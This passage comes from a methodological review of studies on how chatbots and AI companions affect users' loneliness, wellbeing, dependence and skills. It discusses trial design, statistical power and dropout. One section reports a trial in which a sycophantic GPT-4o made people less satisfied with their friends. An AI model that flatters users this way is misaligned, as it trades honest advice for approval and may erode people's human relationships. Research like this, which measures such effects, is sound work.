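Grief by itself shows only that someone valued what they lost, since people also grieve for spouses, dogs and houses they were right to love. De Freitas told Boles that "attachment to an AI is not problematic per se" and that it can make people more resilient. But he sees a risk that a company's decisions will then hurt them. That risk is a drawback of the relationship, even for someone who was better off while it lasted.

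Users who protest when an AI model is withdrawn may be angry at losing a choice rather than attached to the model or dependent on it. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, one small study found that people who felt forced to switch were more likely to demand rights and fair treatment, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. But grief or attachment appeared in 13–17% of posts, however strongly the writer described the switch as forced.

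Other users would accept no substitute. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one of them wrote about a companion. Someone who relies on a chatbot for spreadsheets would take any replacement that does the job, so this reaction is good evidence of a bond with a particular character. Banks surveyed 58 users about the closure of the Soulmate app, and most reacted to it as a serious loss. Many people try to preserve the character. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who write new instructions after an update or move their companion to another platform. These efforts don't show whether the companion was doing them good or they simply couldn't give it up.

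*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes looking at how well people adapt when a particular AI changes. On this view, a lasting inability to cope with the change may be cause for concern, but a strong bond alone is not. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis to test, not an established syndrome.

People who were dependent on an AI companion and people who lost something good for them might write the same post in the first week after losing it. Telling them apart requires asking people about their use before a disruption and following them for much longer than 14 or 30 days. Smokers who quit, for example, often feel terrible at first but later feel better than they did while smoking. If someone enjoyed her companion, had no wish to stop and was still lonelier six months after losing it, she has probably lost something good for her. Someone who had tried several times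 to give it up, panicked for a week when it vanished and was sleeping better months later was probably dependent on it.

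## Measuring effects on wellbeing with randomised trials

A randomised trial can give people an AI system or take one away. Giving people a system measures the effect of using it at a researcher's request, while taking one away measures what existing users gain or lose by stopping. The two effects need not be equal and opposite. For example, someone who has used ChatGPT every day for two years may have got out of the habit of asking colleagues for help, whereas a newcomer who chats for five minutes a day has not.

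Most trials of the first kind give nearly all participants a chatbot and vary its style or the topic of conversation, so they compare one version of the product with another. They can show whether a flattering chatbot leaves people worse off than a neutral one, but not whether either is worse than no chatbot, because that requires a comparison group without one.

### Giving people a chatbot

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a large early randomised trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person a way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). At the end they measured loneliness, social contact with real people,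 emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

No assigned condition had a significant effect on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the reason may be that lonely people talk to a chatbot more. A trial could test whether heavy use causes loneliness by randomly asking some people to use the chatbot for five minutes a day and others for forty.

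The abstract of the March 2025 version reported that voice chatbots at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank at high levels of use. The abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, describes the same 981 people but reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions and mentions no benefit from voice.

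A claim about heavy users depends on grouping people by something they did after random assignment. Suppose talking aloud is so inconvenient that only very lonely people do it for half an hour a day, while plenty of contented people type for that long. Heavy users of the voice chatbot would then be lonelier than heavy users of the text one, even if voice had no effect on anyone.

Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. Comparing two voices with text, and two topics with open-ended chat, on four outcomes takes 16 tests. If nothing had any effect, there would still be about a 50–50 chance of at least one false alarm. Investigators should check for a newer version of any paper they rely on, and look first for the simple comparison between whole groups.

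The assigned topic did change something else. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, went back to the same trial and looked at whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. These are the shares who would choose AI:

| Assigned conversations | Before | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
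| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

In the personal group, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%, though people could choose both. A month of personal conversations changed people's stated preferences but had no detectable effect on how lonely they were.

Random assignment should have made the groups similar at the start, but the "before" column shows differences that chance would produce less than 1% of the time with about 330 people in each group. Dropout may be the reason. The analysis covers 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because the researchers excluded those who missed daily sessions or surveys. Someone who dislikes confiding in a chatbot is more likely to give up if the study requires it every day. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, so the shift is probably real, but it applies to people who were willing to continue with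 the study.

### How many people a trial needs

A result of "no significant effect" means little until one knows how small an effect the trial could have found. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal groups and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm,

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

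where d is the effect in SD. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD therefore takes about 1,570 people per group. Because d is squared, an effect half that size would take four times as many.

Measuring everyone at the start reduces the number of participants needed. People differ a lot in how lonely they usually are, and a baseline questionnaire lets researchers adjust for much of that difference. If the correlation between baseline and final scores is r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². When r is 0.7, this factor is 0.51, and about 800 people per group are enough.

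Trials need more participants when some people don't follow their assignment or drop out. Suppose a fifth of the people assigned to give up AI keep using it as before. The average effect falls to 0.08 SD, and the required sample rises from 800 to 1,250 per group. If a fifth of the participants also drop out, the researchers have to recruit about 1,560 per group, which cancels nearly all of the reduction in sample size from the baseline questionnaire.

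Fang and colleagues had about 327 people for each way of communicating. With the same correlation of 0.7, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 SD. Their null result is decent evidence against large effects of voice or topic, but they could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD.

### Flattery, memory and choice

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of whether a flattering chatbot changes how people feel about their friends. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, often about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as neglecting sleep.

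People who talked to the sycophantic version of the chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent just as much time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 for the neutral version. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends, who take more effort to talk to, began to seem worse by comparison.

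That explanation is plausible but unproven. Social satisfaction was a preregistered but exploratory measure, and three of the four main outcomes, including how well people felt understood by other humans, did not differ detectably between the two versions. The neutral version was also rather artificial, since a second step stripped affirming language from its replies. The group without AI filled in only the first and last surveys, and the published difference in satisfaction is between the two chatbots, so it could mean that flattery lowered satisfaction or that three weeks of impartial advice raised it.

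The versions made no detectable difference to mood. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. If a company let users pick a style, many would therefore choose the one that may make them less satisfied with their friends.

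Personalisation seems to matter less than many people expect. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, one had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and one had no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, and this closeness grew at about the same rate with all three versions.

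The researchers attribute the growing closeness to repeated exposure, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so they can't rule out that people simply became used to answering the questions. The lack of such a group also makes a more worrying result harder to interpret. After five days, people with the remembering or the impersonal version were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while people whose chatbot had a profile were not. A week of thinking about difficult relationships might have the same effect without AI.

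Akbulut and colleagues planned the trial to detect effects of 0.30 SD, so it could have missed smaller ones. They also divide effects by the variation left over within each person, which is smaller than the variation between people. The daily rise in closeness is 0.19 SD by their method but would be under 0.1 SD by the usual one, so effect sizes can't be compared across papers without checking what each was divided by.

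In all these trials, participants were assigned a chatbot. Outside a trial, people usually choose whether to confide in a chatbot, and that choice can change the result. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their preference.

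Among people who had chosen AI, those who got it reported more empathy and enjoyment than those who got a human. Among people who had chosen a human, AI and human partners received similar ratings, apart from slightly higher satisfaction with AI. A language model rated the chatbot's messages as equally empathetic for both groups, so the difference lay in how people experienced them.

A trial that assigns AI to everyone may understate the benefits to those who would choose it. Researchers can avoid this by asking about preferences before assignment and reporting results separately for people who would choose AI and those who would not. But preferences may change with experience. After a single conversation with AI, 70% of people said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. The alternative to AI was a stranger, and the results might differ if it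 were a close friend.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several universities, did compare an AI system with none and found a small benefit. Over a semester, loneliness fell among students with an AI wellbeing tool, and fell slightly less among students without it. Without the second group, the tool would have seemed responsible for the whole improvement, but most of it happened anyway, probably because students make friends as the term goes on.

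### Taking ChatGPT away

The first type of trial provides little evidence about people for whom AI is already a habit. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. Nearly all participants used AI mainly for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection.

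The table compares the changes in the two groups during the two weeks:

| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 SD |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 SD |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 SD (not significant) |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 SD (not significant, but the gap grew) |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 SD (not significant) |
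| Mood and general wellbeing | No significant difference |

Two weeks after the break ended, loneliness was 0.16 SD lower in the group that had given up AI for longer. Mood still did not differ detectably between the groups. People who had held a ChatGPT account longer benefited more, but their usual daily minutes of AI use made no difference.

When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42% described an improvement, 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed results. About 8% said they had asked other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as recipes from relatives. Zhao and colleagues think AI may displace such small exchanges even when people don't use it for company. People who socialised more after one week were also less lonely after two, which fits this explanation. But the researchers did not randomise socialising,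 and people who feel less lonely may go out more.

The main estimate's p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to −0.01 SD, so the effect on loneliness could be close to zero. The researchers had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD, three times as large as the one they found. Given the trial's actual precision, only an estimate of at least 0.09 SD would have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the trial would usually have missed it, and any significant estimate would have been far too large. The rise from 0.10 to 0.16 SD at follow-up is well within the margin of error.

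### Other explanations for the result

People in the two-week group received $80 if they complied, and those in the one-day group received $5.71. Some people in the two-week group may have felt better about the two weeks, or gone out more, because they expected the money. Researchers could test this by giving the one-day group the same total for a task unrelated to AI.

The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People like the 12% in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey who refused even $500 to go a month without chatbots would have declined. Nobody knows whether a break would have helped them more than others or hurt them.

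**Participants can't be blinded** to whether they have given up ChatGPT. Those who have heard that technology isolates people may report feeling less lonely after giving it up because they expect to. Requiring the comparison group to abstain for one day helps a little, because everyone is then in a study about giving up AI.

At the follow-up, people from the two-week group reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the others did. Yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ detectably in messages or minutes. The records cover only one product and vary greatly between people, so the self-reports and the records could both be accurate. But if people overstated how much they had cut down, they may also have overstated how much their social lives had improved. However, people who wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported a better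 mood as well, and the two-week group did not.

By the end of the two weeks, 86% of the long-break group were still answering surveys, compared with 74% of the one-day group, presumably because the one-day group had little money at stake. If the extra dropouts from the one-day group were people whose loneliness was falling, their absence would make that group look lonelier than it was.

The gap in dropout is about 37 people. For dropout to explain the whole effect, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.7 SD more than that of the people who stayed. That is a large difference for two weeks, so dropout could explain part of the effect but probably not all of it. Reweighting the data to allow for dropout gave similar estimates.

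A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites, but only in Chrome. The researchers could also see new ChatGPT conversations from any device on the same account. For Gemini or Claude on a phone, they relied on self-reports, and admitting use could cost a participant $80. Among people who finished the study, 81% of the two-week group complied fully, as far as the researchers could tell. Undetected use would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the effect of a real break. If those who didn't fully comply got no benefit, the effect on those who did would be about 0.12 SD.

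OpenAI paid participants through a grant but had no role in the design or analysis. The funding is little reason to doubt a result that is unfavourable to its product.

### Lessons from social media

Zhao and colleagues borrowed their design from research on social media, where trials are much larger. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a study run before the 2020 US election, in which people received $150 to leave one of the platforms for six weeks, or $25 to leave for one week. The study included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Meta deactivated the accounts and could see who logged back in.

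Leaving Facebook for longer improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations (SD). Leaving Instagram for longer improved it by 0.041 SD, but this effect was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the many outcomes tested. The Facebook effect would move a typical person past about 2 in every 100 others. It is 22% as large as the average effect of psychological treatments such as mindfulness courses in one large review.

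In an unplanned analysis, women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group by age and sex. This result fits public worries about young women but needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

Dropout in the Facebook trial differed by only two percentage points between the groups, a far smaller gap than in the ChatGPT trial. Allcott and colleagues scaled up their estimates to represent full abstinence, while the 0.10 SD for ChatGPT is an average that includes people who broke the rules. Averaged the same way, the Facebook figure would be about 0.05 SD. This doesn't show that ChatGPT is twice as harmful as Facebook, because one figure is for loneliness and the other for mood, and the ChatGPT interval includes values well below 0.05.

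In the Facebook and Instagram experiments, some participants let the researchers record their phone use, which showed where their time went. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones overall. People who left Instagram moved all of that time to other apps. The Instagram trial therefore largely compared Instagram with other apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and could not detect any harm they have in common.

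An earlier experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), found that people who left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections spent more time with friends and family, watched more television alone, and reported higher wellbeing. But that study relied on self-reported time use, and the later phone records showed a smaller move offline. Zhao's team also relied on self-reports of social contact, so a future trial of AI should measure some of that contact independently, for instance by asking a participant's friend.

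Allcott and colleagues also applied standard non-experimental methods to their Facebook data and compared the estimates with those from their randomised experiment. The non-experimental estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions. A correlation between time spent using a product and poor wellbeing, such as the link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness, may therefore exaggerate or hide the harm the product does.

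### Which null results are informative

The AI trials detected no effect on mood from either a few weeks with a particular kind of chatbot or a fortnight without AI. These results are weaker evidence of no effect than they appear, given the size of effect each trial could have detected. The figures below assume a correlation of 0.7 for the first two trials and follow from the published results for the others.

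| Trial | Comparison | Smallest effect it had an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Voice with text | 0.16 SD |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic with neutral AI | 0.15 SD |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks with one day without AI (loneliness) | 0.13 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm with detached AI | 0.07 SD |
| Allcott and colleagues | Six weeks with one week off Facebook | 0.05 SD |

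Only Kirk and colleagues' null result on wellbeing comes close to excluding an effect as small as that of giving up Facebook, but their trial had no group without AI. For the ChatGPT users who took a break, the interval for mood at follow-up runs from about −0.07 to 0.22 SD, which is too wide to conclude that mood did not change. Giving up ChatGPT might improve mood several times as much as giving up Facebook does, or make it slightly worse.

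The trials found more consistent effects on preferences. In three of them, people who had talked to an AI about personal matters became more inclined to do so again, or less inclined to turn to humans. Attitudes may change sooner than wellbeing, or more easily. None of these trials followed people long enough to see whether they later confided less in their friends.

Two pairs of findings conflict less than they appear to. Ibrahim and colleagues compared chatbots with one another and found no difference in time spent with others, while ChatGPT users who took a break saw more people. These results could both be true if each chatbot displaces the same amount of company. An AI wellbeing tool made students slightly less lonely, and giving up ChatGPT did the same for a different group of people. A tool designed to improve wellbeing can help students while a general assistant makes it unnecessary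 to ask a colleague for advice. Investigators should therefore be wary of any single figure for the effect of "AI" on loneliness.

### What a few weeks cannot show

Short trials can overstate or understate harm. People may feel better during their first two weeks without ChatGPT, then lose that benefit. Or those weeks may be the hardest, and the trial may end before they feel better. If two years of asking a chatbot instead of a friend has ended the friendship, two weeks without the chatbot won't restore it, so the trial won't detect the harm. Trials of new users can miss the same loss because it hasn't happened yet.

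These trials are also too small to detect rare harm. If a product triggered a crisis in one user in 1,000, a group of 300 people would most likely contain no cases. A trial of scattered volunteers also cannot show what would change if everybody stopped using AI. The models tested may be outdated too. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

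Panel studies such as *Living with AI Companions* (2026) follow people who decide for themselves how much to use AI, which avoids the expense of paying them to change. Longer trials would give clearer evidence about cause, but paying 800 people $40 a week to stay away from AI for a year would cost about $1.7 million, before other expenses. The people most willing to accept would probably be those who had the least use for AI.

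## Following users over time with surveys

Surveys can follow people for far longer than the few weeks that most trials last, and there are many users of AI companions to follow. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, 33% said they had an AI companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

Lonely people may be more likely to start using an AI companion, which researchers call reverse causation. They survey the same users repeatedly to try to distinguish this from harm caused by the companion.

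### A single survey of companion users

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. About 12% said they used chatbots mainly for companionship. Their wellbeing was 0.48 lower than that of equally heavy users who came mainly for entertainment, practical help or curiosity. The paper calls this difference standardised, but its other numbers make sense only if the difference is in points on the seven-point questionnaire, in which case it would be about 0.36 standard deviations.

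Heavy use in itself was associated with higher wellbeing, by 0.27 points for each standard deviation. This is partly because the scale for heavy use also includes whether people are proud of using chatbots. The association disappeared when the researchers instead used chat histories donated by 237 participants.

The gap between companionship users and others depended heavily on self-disclosure, meaning how freely people confided in the chatbot. Companionship users scored 0.28 points lower than others among people who confided an average amount, and 0.66 points lower among those who confided one SD more than average. The gap disappeared among those who confided one SD less. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern only when they defined companionship users by their stated main purpose. They could not detect it under a broader definition, which covered the 51% of participants who described their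 chatbot with words such as "friend".

People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation. They also had much lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that companions are worse for isolated people, although Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) gives that impression. The wellbeing gap between companionship users and others was about the same however many close contacts people had.

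Zhang and colleagues say that a single survey can't establish cause. Unhappy people may seek companionship from a chatbot, use it more and tell it more, which would produce all of these results even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

### Comparing earlier and later answers

Surveying users a second time lets researchers check how they have changed. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* describes a hypothetical user, Jonny, whose loneliness score falls from 32, the highest possible, to 22. He has improved a great deal but is probably still lonelier than most people, so anyone who looked only at the final scores might conclude that his chatbot had harmed him.

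A lagged model compares people who were equally lonely at the first survey and tests whether those who used AI more at that point were lonelier at the next one. Researchers then test whether, among people who used AI equally at first, the lonelier ones went on to use it more. If only the second test gives a clear result, the better explanation is reverse causation, meaning that loneliness leads to AI use.

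Lagged models can still produce false alarms, because questionnaires measure loneliness imperfectly. Suppose AI has no effect and nobody's real loneliness changes, but lonelier people use AI more (a correlation of 0.3). Suppose also that 80% of the variation in questionnaire scores reflects real differences and the rest is noise. Of two people with the same first score, the heavier AI user is then probably slightly lonelier. In a lagged model, each extra SD of AI use would therefore appear to raise later loneliness by about 0.06 SD.

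With three or more surveys, researchers can compare each person with their own average rather than with other people. Suppose Ann usually chats for an hour a week and scores 30 for loneliness, while Ben chats for eight hours and scores 60. In months when either of them chats for two hours more than usual, their loneliness score falls by 2 points soon afterwards. Comparing Ann with Ben would suggest that chatting makes people lonely, but comparing each of them with their own average would suggest that it makes them less lonely.

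Within-person comparisons remove the influence of anything stable, such as shyness or a remote home, but not of things that change, such as a bereavement that makes someone lonelier and also leads them to a chatbot. The method can also find benefits. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied it to 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 to 98 and found that using the internet socially predicted slightly less loneliness at the next survey, several years later.

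Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) is the best-known study of AI companionship that tests both directions. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys, spaced four months apart. In each survey, 26–30% of respondents had recently used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

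People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. This pattern suggests that isolation and chatbot use may reinforce each other. But when Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, while chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected.

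Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a habit is unlikely to change it within months. That is reasonable, but the isolation result also depends on a single question, and testing two measures makes a chance result more likely. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory. They also recorded major life events, which didn't predict more chatbot use, so breakups or house moves are less likely to explain the findings. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because the first finding held on both measures.

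### The Character.AI panel

*Living with AI Companions*, by many of the same researchers as the Character.AI survey, surveyed 1,182 users of that app and followed up with 439 of them an average of 12 months later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

The researchers propose that people who use companions heavily tend to continue doing so, that this leaves them less time with other people, and that less human contact lowers their wellbeing. These are the estimates for intensity of use:

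| Link in the proposed path | Estimate | Timing of the two measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier use at the start goes with heavier use later | 0.42 SD | A year apart |
| Heavier use goes with less time with people in person | −0.17 SD | Both at the second survey |
| More time with people goes with higher wellbeing | 0.14 SD | Both at the second survey |

Multiplying the three links gives about −0.01 SD, so through this path, someone whose use was one SD heavier at the start would have lower wellbeing a year later by an amount too small to notice. The effect along the wider path, from early use through later use to wellbeing by any route, is −0.03 SD, or −0.06 SD without the 108 people who had stopped. Measurement noise alone could produce estimates this small.

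Timing is a more serious problem. Only the first link spans the year, and few people would doubt its finding that heavy users tend to remain heavy users. The links that concern harm come from answers people gave on the same day. A man who became depressed a month before the second survey might see his friends less and talk to his chatbot more, and his answers would fit the proposed path even though his depression came first. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so the panel can't show that anyone's human contact fell.

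The researchers tried to address this by simulating chatbot use between the two surveys as a mixture of each person's first and last answers. Chatbot use was still linked to lower wellbeing, but the link weakened as the mixture gave more weight to the first answers. This would happen if unhappiness were driving current use, but also if only recent use affected wellbeing. Running a third survey, and asking about human contact in all three, would be much more informative than simulating answers.

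### Dropout

Only 37% of the panel's original participants answered the second survey. Much of the loss was probably unrelated to their chatbots, because about 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. Of the roughly 478 who remained, about 92% took part. But people who leave a survey website may differ from people who stay, for instance because they have found a full-time job.

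Suppose that 30% of the 439 people who returned had got worse over the year, or about 132 people. The true share among all 1,182 depends on what happened to the 743 who are missing:

| Share of the missing people who got worse | Share of all 1,182 who got worse |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 43% |
| All | 74% |

The data alone can't narrow the range of 11% to 74%. The extremes are far-fetched, but an investigator who reports only 30% is assuming that the missing people fared like the rest. It is better to publish the table and argue for a plausible part of the range.

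In this panel, each extra standard deviation of wellbeing at the first survey reduced the odds of returning for the second by about 27%, and each extra standard deviation of heavy use reduced them by about 37%. Average wellbeing fell from 4.8 out of 7 at the first survey to 4.4 at the second, but by a rough calculation, the loss of happier participants would explain more than half of that drop. Dropout can also distort the link between use and wellbeing. If heavy users who were doing well were especially likely to drop out, the remaining sample would make heavy use look worse than it is.

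The simplest correction for dropout is weighting. If one in five lonely participants returns, researchers count each one who returns as five people. This assumes that lonely people who returned fared like lonely people who didn't, and makes the same assumption about every other characteristic the researchers recorded. Weighting fails if people left because of something that happened after the first survey, such as falling in love or becoming too depressed to answer emails.

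*Living with AI Companions* uses a Heckman correction to try to allow for unrecorded reasons for returning or dropping out. The researchers first use each person's answers at the start to estimate their chance of returning. From that chance, they estimate how strongly unrecorded factors favoured returning, on average, among similar people who did return. They then include this number in the model of wellbeing.

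The correction assumes that the unrecorded influences follow a particular bell-shaped distribution. To work reliably, it also needs a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The panel's best candidate is the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted returning. But someone who spends hours a day at home on paid surveys may well see fewer people, and in-person contact is one of the panel's outcomes. Participants with a high predicted chance of returning did report spending less time with others. The correction is better than ignoring dropout, but it replaces one assumption with others that are harder to check.

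### Reddit posts before and after Replika

Researchers can avoid some dropout by using records that people leave anyway. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep". They collected each user's posts from the year before and the year after the user first appeared in a Replika forum. The study is a quasi-experiment, which imitates a trial but does not assign people to groups at random.

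The comparison groups were people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about neither. The researchers matched Replika users with people in these groups whose earlier behaviour suggested a similar chance of taking up Replika, then compared how much each group changed. For example, if the share of posts expressing loneliness rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% among the others, the estimated effect would be 0.6 percentage points.

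After people started using Replika, their posts expressed more loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than expected from the comparison groups. The posts also expressed more grief and focused more on other people, and Yuan and colleagues regard the results as mixed. In interviews, 18 companion users described similarly mixed effects, including emotional support and practice for social situations but also withdrawal from other people.

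Matching adjusts for differences that show up in a person's earlier posts, but not for a divorce that happens the same week they download Replika, and people often try a companion just when life gets worse. The first forum post may also come long after the first conversation. Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 also drew upset users to the forums, and some of their grief was about Replika itself. An investigator could repeat the analysis without anyone who first posted that month or any posts from Replika forums.

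### Benefits and types of user

Other studies report that AI companions help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom said without prompting that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports should be taken seriously, but a survey of current users misses people who had bad experiences and quit. *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* followed users of the Korean chatbot Luda Lee and found encouraging results, but it had no comparison group, so the users might have improved anyway.

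*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed vocational students three times. Students who felt more supported by AI at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported by AI also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried to compare each student with their own average, but the calculation did not reach a stable answer, so differences between students may explain both results.

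Some researchers suspect that different types of user fare differently, which averages would hide. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who had an intimate bond with it. The closer the bond, the more the relationship made people feel cared for, but the groups differed only slightly in general loneliness.

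*Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also found five groups, among 1,090 people in China. Those who relied on AI most for emotional support and company had by far the lowest wellbeing, averaging 1.73 compared with 3.60 for those who got little support of any kind from AI. That gap of about three standard deviations is implausibly large. The same people reported the least need for support from others, so the gap may come from a scoring error or a habit of ticking one end of the scale. Sorting methods also produce groups whether or not distinct types exist, and Sahandi and Banks interpret their groups as points on a continuum. Types are worth using only if they reappear in new samples and predict who later gets better or worse.

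Many of the conflicting results could all be true because they cover different periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that companions relieve loneliness, and Dunn's earlier work found that people feel good straight after talking to a chatbot. She argues that this "doesn't mean that they're great over the long term". Suppose each evening's conversation lowers a man's loneliness by 5 points until bedtime, but the habit leads him to see his friends a little less, which raises his usual level by 1 point a month. After a year he would be 12 points lonelier, even though he reported relief every night.

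The effect of a chatbot also depends on what it is compared with, since using one may be better than spending an evening alone but worse than seeing a friend. To test whether short-term relief and gradual harm occur in the same people, researchers could ask companion users how lonely they feel before and after a random sample of conversations, and survey them every month about loneliness and time with friends. If the people who get the most relief from conversations also see their friends less as the months pass, the companion is probably replacing time with friends. If they see their friends as much as before or more, the relief is more likely to be a real gain.

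## Measuring loss of skill and independent judgement

Someone who feels well and sees plenty of friends may still have become worse at writing, arithmetic or judging a quarrel. The person's work can hide the loss if an AI system helps to produce it, so researchers have to take the AI away. The full test has four steps:

1. Test everyone without AI.
2. Randomly assign half of them to practise with AI and half to practise without it.
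3. Remove the AI and give both groups the same new problems.
4. Test both groups again some weeks later to see whether any difference lasts.

Suppose both groups get 50% right on the first test. During practice, the AI group gets 90% right and the other group 60%. In the final test, the AI group gets 55% and the other group 65%. Using AI raised practice scores by 30 points but left people 10 points worse off in the final test than practising alone would have, so practice scores alone would be misleading. The AI group still improved from 50% to 55%, which means they learned less but didn't lose skill. Studies that skip the first test can't distinguish slower learning from a loss of skill.

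Practice scores rise because the AI does part of the work, which can also harm the user's ability. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on a long-standing finding in psychology that learning often lasts longer when practice feels hard. People learn partly by recalling a method, noticing a mistake and correcting it, so an assistant that takes over these steps also takes away some of the learning.

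People may not notice the difference between doing well with an AI's help and doing well alone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players of a board game finished with more pieces when an AI helped them (27 out of 64, compared with 22 for people without it), but had no reliable advantage when they later played alone. They still rated their solo success higher than people who had never had the AI rated theirs.

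### Students

Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised field experiment with nearly 1,000 students in Turkish high-school maths classes. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. A third group had no AI.

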